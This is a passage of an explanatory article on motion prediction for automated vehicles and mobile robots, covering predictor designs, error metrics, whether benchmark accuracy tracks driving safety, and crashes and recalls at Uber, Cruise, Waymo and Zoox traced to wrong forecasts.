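# Adversarially Fragile Motion Prediction in Automated Driving and Mobile Robots: Hazards and Safety Assurance

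## How cars and robots predict the motion of others

Motion prediction, also called trajectory prediction, is the task of estimating where other road users or people will be over the next few seconds, given their recent movement and their surroundings. Automated vehicles and mobile robots that work among people depend on it because they must choose a path before the future movements of others are known. Human drivers also predict motion, for example when they slow down for a car that is drifting towards the lane marking. In a machine, a model called the predictor produces a forecast, which consists of one or more future paths, often with a probability for each. The machine whose movement is being planned is called the ego vehicle (or ego robot), and any other moving road user or person is called an agent.

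### One cycle of the pipeline

When an automated car nears a junction as another car approaches from the opposite direction, its sensors first measure the scene. In Waymo's robotaxis, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar uses laser pulses to measure distance and supplies the geometry, cameras capture road signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speeds, even through heavy rain or fog. Detection software turns the readings into a list of objects. Tracking software links each object to its earlier appearances. For example, it treats a box 20 metres ahead and a box that was 21 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago as one oncoming car with a history. The predictor uses these histories, and usually a map, to forecast how the objects will move. The planner then chooses a path and speed for the automated car, the controller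 converts that choice into steering and braking commands, and the cycle repeats with new readings.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) cites two open driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, as examples of this design, and treats prediction as the last part of perception. Whether or not prediction is classed as perception, the predictor works from the tracker's output and has no independent view of the road, so it can process a tracking error as if it were real motion.

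### The prediction problem

Suppose N agents surround the ego vehicle. For each agent the predictor receives a history H, the last few seconds of positions at fixed intervals, often with speed and heading. It also receives a map M, which lists lanes and boundaries as rows of points with labels. For each agent it returns K future paths Y, each with a probability p:

(H1, …, HN, M) → (Y1, p1), …, (YK, pK), where p1 + … + pK = 1

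The predictor *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) uses essentially this formulation. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops the condition that the probabilities sum to one, on the grounds that a planner needs only their ranking.

On nuScenes, a dataset of city driving, Zhang and colleagues gave their predictors four past positions per agent, covering two seconds, and had them predict twelve future positions, covering six seconds. The length of time a forecast covers is its horizon, usually between three and eight seconds. With so little input, small changes to the history can shift the forecast a long way, as Zhang and colleagues found. Sparse input also reduces accuracy. In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) thinned a five-second history from ten observations a second to one, retrained their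 network on the thinner data, and found that its average error grew by 20%.

Forecasts quickly become outdated, so the system repeats the whole computation at every time step. Xu and colleagues found that three research predictors running on a desktop graphics card took 36 to 127 milliseconds per scene, or roughly 8 to 28 forecasts a second.

### Why one past has several futures

An oncoming car at a junction may go straight on or turn across the ego vehicle's path, and its last few seconds of movement can fit both. A predictor that gave only one path and minimised its average error would tend to forecast a path between the two, which no driver would take. Predictors therefore output K possible paths, called modes.

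Training such a predictor is difficult because each recorded scene contains only the one future that happened. The usual remedy, winner-take-all training, corrects whichever of the K paths came closest to the recording and largely leaves the rest unchanged. According to Zhou and colleagues, this often produces several near-copies of the same path, with confidence scores that hardly distinguish them. Their model generates the paths one at a time, conditioning each on the earlier ones, which discourages copies.

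Agents also constrain one another's motion. If one car yields, another can merge. Predicting six possible paths separately for each of four cars gives 1,296 combinations, many of which would put two cars in the same place at once. Some predictors therefore forecast all the agents' paths jointly and give each combined future a single score.

A car's motion is more constrained than a pedestrian's. A car cannot move sideways, and its steering limits how sharply it can turn. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard simplification, the kinematic bicycle model, which calculates the next position, heading and speed from the current ones and two controls, acceleration and the curvature of the path. Lanes and traffic rules further limit a car's likely paths. A pedestrian can stop suddenly or turn round on the spot, and the predictor has no lane to help it work out where she is going.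 When Xu and colleagues mapped 50,000 short stretches of recorded motion by similarity, the pedestrians clustered at low speeds with turns in all directions, while cars and buses turned much more regularly.

This may partly explain why learning helps less with pedestrians. Gadzhiev and Morochko compared a small neural network with a constant-velocity assumption, under which everyone keeps their present velocity. The network's average error was about a quarter lower across all agents, but the constant-velocity assumption was more accurate for pedestrians. The network had no map or information about neighbours, and only 1,589 of the 24,984 test cases were pedestrians. If the training data had a similar mix, the network learned mostly from vehicles, so the result is weak evidence about how well larger predictors can handle pedestrians.

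### Three families of predictor

Recurrent networks process a history one step at a time and carry forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the agent's motion so far. Gadzhiev and Morochko used a common type, the LSTM, whose last hidden state feeds a layer that outputs all 60 future positions at once. An early version received only coordinates and failed to learn velocity, and its average error was 12.3 metres, against 4.3 for the constant-velocity rule. The researchers then added the displacement between successive points as an input. A network like this predicts each agent's motion without considering other agents. Social-LSTM, an early and influential design, added layers that pool information from neighbouring agents. When recurrent predictors generate the future step by step, each output becomes the next input, so errors accumulate towards the horizon.

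Graph networks represent the scene as linked nodes. A node may stand for an agent or a piece of lane, and the network updates each node's summary with information from the nodes linked to it. Trajectron++, one of the models that researchers attack most often, uses a sequence model to summarise each agent's past and a graph network to summarise the influence of other agents. LaneGCN applies a graph network to the road, so that information travels along connected lanes. Cao and colleagues object to handling time and interaction separately, because a split design can lose the connection between what one agent did a second ago and what another agent does now.

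Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, address the objection with attention. For each element of the scene, the model computes weights for the other elements available to it and combines their information accordingly. In AgentFormer, an agent's state at one moment can directly affect another agent's state at a later one. A pedestrian's step off the kerb can thus affect the forecast for an approaching car without first being summarised. QCNet, whose scene encoder many later models reuse, alternates between attention over time, over the map and over other agents. MoCAR compresses motion into 1.5-second segments and generates a six-second future as four of them. After each segment, it looks up the lanes and neighbours around the predicted endpoint, since those nearby at the start may no longer be relevant.

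### Measuring the error

Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one, averaged over all time steps up to the horizon. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. For example, suppose a car drives straight through a junction at 4 metres per second, and a predictor gives two paths for it. Positions are written as (metres ahead, metres to the left).

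| Time | Actual position | Path A: turns left (60%) | Error of A | Path B: goes straight (40%) | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 m | (4, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 s | (8, 0) | (8, 1) | 1 m | (7.5, 0) | 0.5 m |
| 3 s | (12, 0) | (9, 4) | 5 m | (11, 0) | 1 m |

Path A has an ADE of (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 metres and an FDE of 5 metres. Path B has an ADE of 0.5 metres and an FDE of 1 metre.

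Best-of-K error, written minADE or minFDE with K as a subscript, counts only the closest of the K predicted paths to the truth. With K = 1, the predictor is scored on its most probable path, here the mistaken left turn, so minADE is 2 metres and minFDE is 5 metres. With K = 2, they fall to 0.5 and 1 metre. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the K paths ends within a set distance of the true endpoint, 2 metres by the Argoverse convention. The example is a miss at K = 1 and a hit at K = 2. Some benchmarks also penalise misplaced confidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the formula for the Brier variant of FDE, which adds the square of one minus the probability of the closest path. In the example, the result at K = 2 is 1 + 0.6² = 1.36.

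*PanguMotion* (2026) interprets scores at K = 1 as reflecting accuracy in practical decisions and scores at K = 6 as reflecting how well the predicted paths cover what might happen. Best-of-K scoring makes a predictor look more accurate than it is in use, because it counts only the path closest to what happened, and the planner has to act before knowing which path that is. Neither kind of score measures safety, because a small average error can cause a collision and a large one may not.

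### Datasets and current scores

Four datasets dominate the research. nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset come from sensor-equipped vehicles in city traffic. ETH/UCY is older and much smaller, and consists of pedestrians filmed from above. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the basic format that the driving datasets share. Each scene has a history and a future, separated by a reference moment, and the scenes are split into separate sets for training, validation and testing. Argoverse 2 has about 250,000 scenes from six US cities. Each scene covers five seconds of history and six seconds of future, with ten positions per second.

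The table gives results on its test set. The first two rows come from Gadzhiev and Morochko. The rest come from Xu and colleagues, who left out entries that combine several models (ensembles).

| Predictor | ADE, K = 1 | FDE, K = 1 | minADE, K = 6 | minFDE, K = 6 | Miss rate, K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 4.40 m | 11.62 m | – | – | – |
| LSTM, history only | 3.11 m | 8.25 m | – | – | – |
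| QCNet | 1.69 m | 4.30 m | 0.65 m | 1.29 m | 16% |
| DeMo | 1.49 m | 3.74 m | 0.61 m | 1.17 m | 13% |
| DONUT | 1.66 m | 4.06 m | 0.63 m | 1.16 m | 14% |
| MoCAR | 1.61 m | 4.08 m | 0.62 m | 1.17 m | 13% |

The leading models perform about equally well, and all of them do far better than constant velocity. But the path that the best model rates most probable still ends nearly 4 metres from the truth on average, about the length of a small car. With six guesses, the closest ends within about 1.2 metres on average. How much of that gain a planner can use depends on whether the predicted probabilities are reliable. Xu and colleagues say that they evaluated their scores only for ranking and that nobody has tested whether the scores suit a planner. The averages also obscure larger errors in hard cases. On the validation set, MoCAR's best-of-six final error was 1.07 metres, with a 12% miss rate,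 when the agent's heading changed by less than 45 degrees, and 1.99 metres, with a 28% miss rate, when it changed by more.

The main score on Waymo Open Motion, soft mAP, is higher when a predictor places high confidence on paths close to the truth. Zhou and colleagues report that in the 2024 challenge's test results, an ensemble of MTR v3, which also used lidar data, scored 0.497, while their own ensemble scored 0.474 and won among entries without lidar. Their ensemble had a best-of-six average displacement error of 0.57 metres. Their single model had a lower soft mAP, 0.449, but a smaller displacement error, 0.53 metres, so which of two predictors ranks higher can depend on the metric. A later version of their model won Waymo's 2025 challenge for interacting agents.

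### Modular and end-to-end designs

Commercial developers arrange these parts in different ways. The most detailed descriptions of their systems come from the companies themselves and also serve as advertising. In its 2026 post, Waymo says that developers in the industry's early years commonly built a specialised module for each task, such as detecting pedestrians or tracking cars, and it calls the result unmaintainable at scale. Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, says that systems in the mid-2010s used learned perception, followed by prediction and planning code that engineers mostly wrote by hand.

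Some developers still keep prediction as a separate step. When the software makes a mistake at a traffic light, engineers at Aurora, another trucking company, can check whether it missed the signal, misread it or mispredicted what another driver would do. Torc divides its current software into perception, prediction and planning modules, trains all three together, and puts fixed rules around them.

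Waymo comes closer to using a single model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast sensor-fusion encoder and a slower vision-language model that both feed a "World Decoder". The decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's own trajectory. Training signals pass back through the whole network, but the system still represents objects and road elements explicitly, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) lists "agent predictions" as an output beside "driving actions". Motional also describes a learned planner that handles prediction and planning as one task.

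Tesla and Wayve present their systems as end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data into driving decisions without hand-built stages in between. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who concedes that the company's older modular code was much easier to debug but says that "codifying human values was really difficult". An end-to-end network does not have to output a forecast for the cyclist ahead. Its internal numbers may still encode a prediction of her movement, but without an explicit forecast, nobody can compute an ADE and a later check has nothing to inspect.

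Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out in the same article that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a network, and that a network with distinct modules can qualify. By that definition, the systems of Waymo, Torc, Tesla and Wayve are all end-to-end, but they differ in how much engineers can learn from their intermediate outputs. Waymo's intermediate outputs are not public. Neither of the company's posts gives a displacement error for the predictor in its cars, and the benchmark scores above are for research models.

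## When a wrong prediction becomes a hazard

A motion prediction error is a difference between the forecast and what the agent does. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in some traffic situation, such as a car holding its speed towards a point that a cyclist will reach at the same moment. Harm is injury or damage. As Cao and colleagues note, a large average displacement error (ADE) does not directly entail a collision, because several other things have to go wrong first.

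Suppose the predictor predicts that a cyclist will wait at a side road, but she rides out. The error has no effect if the car turns off before it reaches her, but it creates a hazard if the car is heading for her path and keeps its speed because of the forecast. The hazard causes no harm if the cyclist brakes, or if the next forecast is right and the car still has enough room to stop.

Crashes also occur without prediction error. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) gave a planner the true future movements of everyone around the simulated car, and the car still caused collisions in 6 of 50 scenes.

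### How a planner uses forecasts

A typical planner compares possible paths by cost and takes the cheapest. A path costs more the further it strays from the lane, the harder it makes the car brake or steer, and the closer it brings the car to other agents. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, wrote out such a cost for city driving:

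cost = θ1 × (distance from lane centre)² + θ2 × (angle to lane)² + θ3 × (distance to goal)² + θ4 × φ(distance to nearest agent now) + θ5 × (control effort)² + θ6 × φ(expected closest distance over the next 3 seconds)

The function φ is bell-shaped, with its peak at zero distance. Ivanovic and Pavone chose the weights θ so that minimising the cost would reproduce human drivers' paths in 128 nuScenes scenes. Only the last term uses forecasts, and its weight was 0.24, compared with 11.9 for the agents' present positions. Including it brought the computed paths only about 4 centimetres closer to the human ones, measured by the largest deviation in each scene. Forecasts therefore added little in ordinary driving. Bouzidi and colleagues observe that most recorded scenes involve hardly any interaction, so the small average effect does not mean that forecasts are unimportant when paths cross.

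A prediction error matters only if it changes which path the planner chooses, or when it chooses it. Suppose the planner assigns braking a penalty of 5, for the delay and discomfort, and holding speed a penalty of 2 plus 100 times the probability of a collision. It then brakes whenever that probability exceeds 3%. If the forecast implies 10% when the true probability is 40%, the error has no effect because the car brakes either way. A forecast that implies 2% when the true probability is 4% keeps the car from braking, even though the error is one-fifteenth as large in percentage points.

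Learned driving policies have no explicit formula for scoring plans, but researchers can test whether their plans depend on predictions. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that estimate a vehicle's future position from a network's internal activity. They then altered that activity, in effect changing the network's prediction of where a neighbouring vehicle would go. Across three models, the ego plan changed in 113 of 181 cases. In the rest it stayed much the same, and some plans were sound even though the prediction was wrong. The researchers read the plans from inside the networks and did not let the altered models drive, so the experiment shows that predictions influence plans but does not measure how many crashes correcting a prediction would prevent.

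### Same error, different danger

Two cars travel side by side at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Each is 2 metres wide and centred in its own 3.5-metre lane, which leaves 1.5 metres between them. The left car is the agent and drives straight on, and the right car is the ego vehicle. One forecast places the agent too far ahead in its lane, by 0.5 metres after one second, 1 metre after two and 1.5 metres after three. Another has the same errors sideways, towards the ego vehicle. Both have an ADE of 1 metre and an FDE of 1.5 metres.

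At this speed, an error of 1.5 metres along the lane amounts to a tenth of a second, and the planner has no reason to react. In the sideways forecast, the gap between the cars closes completely by the third second, so a planner that acts on it will brake or swerve to avoid a car that is staying in its lane. If the agent instead drifts across while the predictor forecasts that it will go straight, the ADE is again 1 metre, but the planner holds its course into a side collision.

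### Four dangerous kinds of error

When the predictor misses a conflict, as with the drifting car it expected to go straight, the planner has no reason to slow down or move over. The automated car may continue as if the road were clear until a later forecast or a separate safety check catches the conflict, or the other driver reacts.

A falsely predicted conflict makes the car brake or swerve unnecessarily, and the danger depends on who is nearby. If the car brakes hard from 15 m/s, a driver following 15 metres behind at the same speed with a 1.5-second reaction time will hit it even if she brakes just as hard, because she travels 22.5 metres before braking. Swerving can put the car into an occupied lane. A slow robot in a crowd may stop moving. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, manipulated forecasts led to emergency braking and collisions.

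A correct forecast can also come too late. At 15 m/s, with braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the result depends on when braking starts:

| Delay before braking | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | Stops 6.25 m short |
| 0.5 s | 17.5 m | Hits at about 3.9 m/s |
| 1 s | 10 m | Hits at about 10.2 m/s |

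The spare 6.25 metres allow the car to start braking up to 0.42 seconds late and still stop in time. The slowest predictor that Xu and colleagues timed takes 127 milliseconds per forecast, so the car could lose three forecasts in a row without a collision, but losing four would cause one. The impact after a one-second delay has seven times the energy of the impact after a half-second delay.

Jeon and colleagues found this kind of lateness in two driving policies, one trained on recorded human driving and the other through practice in a simulator. They examined simulated collisions to see when the networks began to register the vehicle they were about to hit. The signal was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before the collision and became clear only in the last second. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 15 metres in that second, which is less than its stopping distance. The evidence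 is stronger for the policy that imitated human drivers, because the other crashed too rarely to provide many cases.

The fourth kind is misplaced confidence in one path. The predictor includes the true path among several but gives most of the probability to another, and the planner commits to that one. Bouzidi and colleagues compared a planner that uses only the most probable path with a contingency planner, which prepares a separate plan for different predicted paths. These plans begin with the same motion, so the car can delay choosing between them until it is clearer what the agent is doing. Across seven predictors, the single-path planner caused collisions in 10% to 18% of the 50 scenes and the contingency planner in 2% to 8%, though the contingency planner drove about 1 m/s slower.

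Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the improvement to hedging between paths. However, the contingency planner also did better when it received the true future and had nothing to hedge against, with one collision instead of six. Part of the gain must therefore come from other differences between the planners. The sample is also small, so each collision counts for two percentage points.

Even with correct probabilities, a planner can overlook a likely crash if it averages distances instead of risks. The last term of Ivanovic and Pavone's cost function averages the closest distance over the predicted paths. If one path has a 60% probability and passes at 10 metres, and another has a 40% probability and ends in a collision, the expected closest distance is 6 metres, which seems safe.

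### Planning-aware metrics

ADE treats all these errors alike. Ivanovic and Pavone proposed to multiply each agent's error by a weight that grows with the planner's sensitivity to that agent, meaning how much the cost changes when the agent's predicted position shifts slightly:

planning-aware error = average over agents of (weight × displacement error)

Ivanovic and Pavone demonstrated the weighting in a simulation where another agent approached the ego vehicle head-on. Two forecasts for the agent had identical displacement errors, but one veered into the ego vehicle's path and the other steered away from it. Their sensitivities were 0.90 and 0.21, respectively, against 0.57 for the path the agent actually took. In this test, each forecast's weight was 1 plus any amount by which its sensitivity exceeded that of the true path. This formula gives weights of 1.33 and 1, so the forecast that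 veered into the ego vehicle's path scores a third worse, although they report a difference of 25%.

This weighting penalises false alarms but not missed conflicts. The agent in the example was coming head-on, so the forecast that moved it out of the way was arguably more dangerous, yet it received no extra weight. More generally, a forecast that wrongly places an agent far from the ego vehicle has a low sensitivity, because φ is nearly flat there. A metric that also accounted for the sensitivity at the agent's true position would catch such cases.

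The method is still informative on real data. On nuScenes, the most probable forecasts of Trajectron++ were most accurate for the vehicles that most influenced the plan. Pedestrian forecasts were worst for those with a moderate influence. Distance was a poor substitute for sensitivity, because the nearest agents are often people on the pavement who never affect the car.

Another approach is to run a planner once with the model's output and once with the ground truth, then compare the plans. PKL, an earlier metric for object detectors, works this way. Ivanovic and Pavone object that the score then depends on the particular planner, and that a flaw in the planner may cause a bad score. But the value of a predictor may also depend on the planner. In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, simple extrapolation of present motion tied for the best overall driving score among the realistic predictors when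 the planner used a single path. It came last with the contingency planner, so a metric that leaves out the planner cannot reproduce both results.

### Does better accuracy mean better driving?

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested the link between prediction error and driving performance. They measured the average displacement error (ADE) of eight predictors, ranging from constant velocity to a transformer, on recordings from a traffic simulator. They then used each predictor to guide a car in the same simulator, in 50 scenarios per experiment, with two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO treats forecasts as certain, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and other agents' reactions. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness.

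ADE on the recordings had no significant correlation with the driving score under either planner. With DESPOT, the driving score even tended to be higher with less accurate predictors. Tran and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to what they call the dynamics gap. In a recording, other road users are responding to the recorded car. An ego vehicle that acts on its own forecasts drives differently, so others respond differently and situations arise that the recording does not contain. ADE measured while the ego vehicle drove this way correlated strongly with the driving score.

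The researchers calculate that the dynamics gap accounts for 77% of the mismatch with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. Percentages for different factors can add up to more than 100%, since the same method attributes 70% of the mismatch with RVO to the change from single-path to best-of-K scoring. The result also concerns general driving quality more than crashes. DESPOT rarely collided, so the researchers counted every approach to within a metre as a collision.

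Computing time also mattered. With the simulator running in real time and DESPOT planning, constant velocity, which takes a millisecond to compute, scored 0.753. An LSTM, which takes 10 milliseconds, scored 0.644, and a nearest-neighbour method, which takes 224, scored 0.526. When the researchers slowed the simulator thirtyfold, the LSTM scored slightly higher than constant velocity, 0.766 to 0.761. A slow predictor leaves the planner less time to search for a good path, which can outweigh the benefit of a better forecast.

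More recent studies mostly confirm that accuracy on recorded data is only weakly linked to driving performance, though they do not always support the same explanation. Bouzidi and colleagues tested current predictors on scenes from real traffic. A version of the predictor MTR with 86% fewer parameters ranked fifth for accuracy on recorded data, yet with the contingency planner it achieved the best driving score of any learned predictor, 0.850 against 0.818 for the full-size MTR. With that planner, driving performance remained good until the prediction error during simulation reached about 1.3 metres. The other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle did, so their reactions cannot explain the mismatch between accuracy and driving score.

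The two groups also disagree about whether consistency between successive forecasts for the same agent matters for driving. Tran and colleagues found that it had little to do with driving performance. Bouzidi and colleagues found that it mattered for the single-path planner, which scored worst with the predictor AutoBot, whose forecasts jumped between manoeuvres and made the car drive jerkily. Both findings rest on fewer than ten predictors. Bouzidi and colleagues chose their 50 scenes because the ego vehicle and another agent had to interact, and most of the learned predictors made errors about 1.5 times as large in these scenes as on the wider validation set. Benchmark averages therefore understate the error in interactive scenes, where a planner most needs the forecast.

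*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) compared forecast error with driving performance over 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. For each of three predictors, driving tended to be somewhat worse in scenes with more accurate forecasts, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40. This may reflect differences between the scenes, since slow, dense traffic may be easy to predict and still make for a slow journey. The result therefore doesn't show that accuracy does harm. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the collision part of the score (0.02 to 0.12). The paper proposes a metric that rewards accuracy in simple scenes and a wide spread of predicted paths in critical ones. Higher scores on this metric go with better driving, but the correlation is only 0.18 to 0.27.

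Studies of the ego vehicle's own planned path support the same conclusion, although they do not test forecasts of other agents. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven driving models and found no significant correlation between the displacement error of their plans and their scores in simulated driving. Across eight models, the simulated driving scores had a correlation of 0.90 with a score that rates each plan on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from runs that ended in a collision were closer to the human driver's path (median distance 1.2 metres) than plans from completed runs (2.0 metres).

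The main contrary evidence comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), in which Waymo researchers trained a series of forecasting models with increasing computing power and adapted each one to drive a simulated car. Forecasting improved with scale, and driving failures fell along a similar curve. The researchers conclude that performance on recorded data "can serve as a good proxy" for performance in simulation. However, all their models shared one simple architecture, whereas the studies that found no link compared different designs, which also vary in speed, consistency and the way they assign probabilities. Waymo's models also drove the car directly instead of passing forecasts to a separate planner. Lower error on recorded data is therefore a reasonable sign of progress when a developer enlarges one design, but a poor basis for choosing between different predictors.

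## Crashes and recalls traced to wrong predictions

Official documents trace six collisions on US roads between 2018 and 2025 at least partly to a wrong prediction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the only fatal collision from the car's recorded data. The manufacturers described the other five in recall reports. A company that finds a safety defect must explain the defect and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. For a robotaxi, the defective part is usually a version of the driving software, which the company has often replaced before it files the report.

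### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (20 m/s). An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. A woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died.

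According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software began predicting an object's path by classifying it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The class usually implied a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software then generated possible paths from the goal and the object's past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still project their path from their velocity if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

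| Time before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and continuing along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Continues along the left lane |
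| 1.5 s | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Besides losing the history, the software had no goal that matched what she was doing. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, it had kept the same classification long enough to have some history again, but it still forecast movement along the lane because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

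Until 1.5 seconds before impact, no forecast put the pedestrian in the car's way, so Uber's planner did not slow down for her. It then planned to pass to her right, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed. The company capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. The software also suppressed braking for one second in such emergencies, because Uber was worried about false alarms. When that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

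The software at first missed the conflict, then recognised it too late. Within Uber's braking limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software still predicted that the woman the car hit would travel along the next lane.

The wrong forecast created the hazard, but the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while her phone streamed a television show as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, an independent safeguard, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other.

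Uber later changed the predictor to keep an object's past positions when its class changed and to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It also ended the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her crossing and began to brake with more than 4 seconds left. This was Uber's own test of many changes at once, so it does not show how much keeping her past positions alone would have helped.

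### Cruise, 2022 and 2023

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. An oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph, where the limit was 25 mph, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), filed as recall 22E-072, the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car. The reflexive planner, a safety feature, braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car instead went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

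The software predicted a conflict that never arose because it was too confident in one path. The other vehicle's lane suggested a right turn, but its speed was evidence against one. Taking a corner with a 15-metre radius at 40 mph requires a sideways acceleration of about 21 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide, so the driver would have had to slow down sharply first. The Cruise car braked, which is usually the cautious response, but this left it in the way of the other vehicle, which was not turning.

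Cruise defended the decision, arguing that the software had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. The police found the other driver most at fault. Cruise nevertheless stopped its cars from making such left turns and reduced the area in which they operated, then gradually reintroduced the turns after a software update on 6 July. It says the updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. Cruise filed the recall, which covered 80 vehicles, at NHTSA's suggestion.

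On 23 March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) for recall 23E-029 that its software had detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software continued to predict that the hidden front would move forward and that the rear would follow it. The car began braking too late.

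This was also a missed conflict that the software detected too late. Uber's software in Tempe had discarded past positions that it needed, whereas Cruise's in San Francisco gave more weight to an expectation based on earlier observations than to the rear section's visible deceleration. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Another update removed it from all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash.

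### Waymo, 2023: one error, two cars

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane beside it. A Waymo car coming up from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

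Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the towed pickup's motion but does not describe the predicted path. Since both cars drove into a vehicle that was visibly ahead of them, the software most likely failed to predict that the pickup would be in their way, perhaps because it expected the pickup to follow the tow truck out of the lane or to move in the direction its wheels or body suggested.

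The second collision shows how one error can repeat across a fleet. Two human drivers might also both misjudge a badly towed pickup, but their habits and experience differ. Two cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in nearly the same situation, and the first collision did not protect the second car. Waymo calls such towing arrangements exceptionally rare, but that doesn't offer much reassurance once one is on the road, because the chance that another Waymo car will hit it then depends on how many of the company's cars it meets. Shared software also makes repair easier, and Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

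### Zoox, 2025: too much confidence at speed

An empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, injuring no one. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the defect, which could arise at speeds above 40 mph when a car creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The robotaxi may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane, plan its path accordingly and be unable to respond in time when the car stops.

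In this case the system relied too heavily on one predicted path, so it responded late. A car that creeps forward may pull out or wait, and a planner that prepares for both, like the contingency planner in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, might have kept enough room to respond.

Zoox found in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 mph but only about 10 metres from 25 mph. Zoox therefore resumed driverless operation on slower roads first, and returned to faster ones after updating its vehicles on 16 and 17 April. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

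### Failures that were not prediction errors

A month later, Zoox recalled its software again, this time for a tracking failure that a more accurate predictor would not have prevented. On 8 May 2025 in San Francisco, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a vehicle that was stationary or barely moving could lose track of a person lying right next to it.

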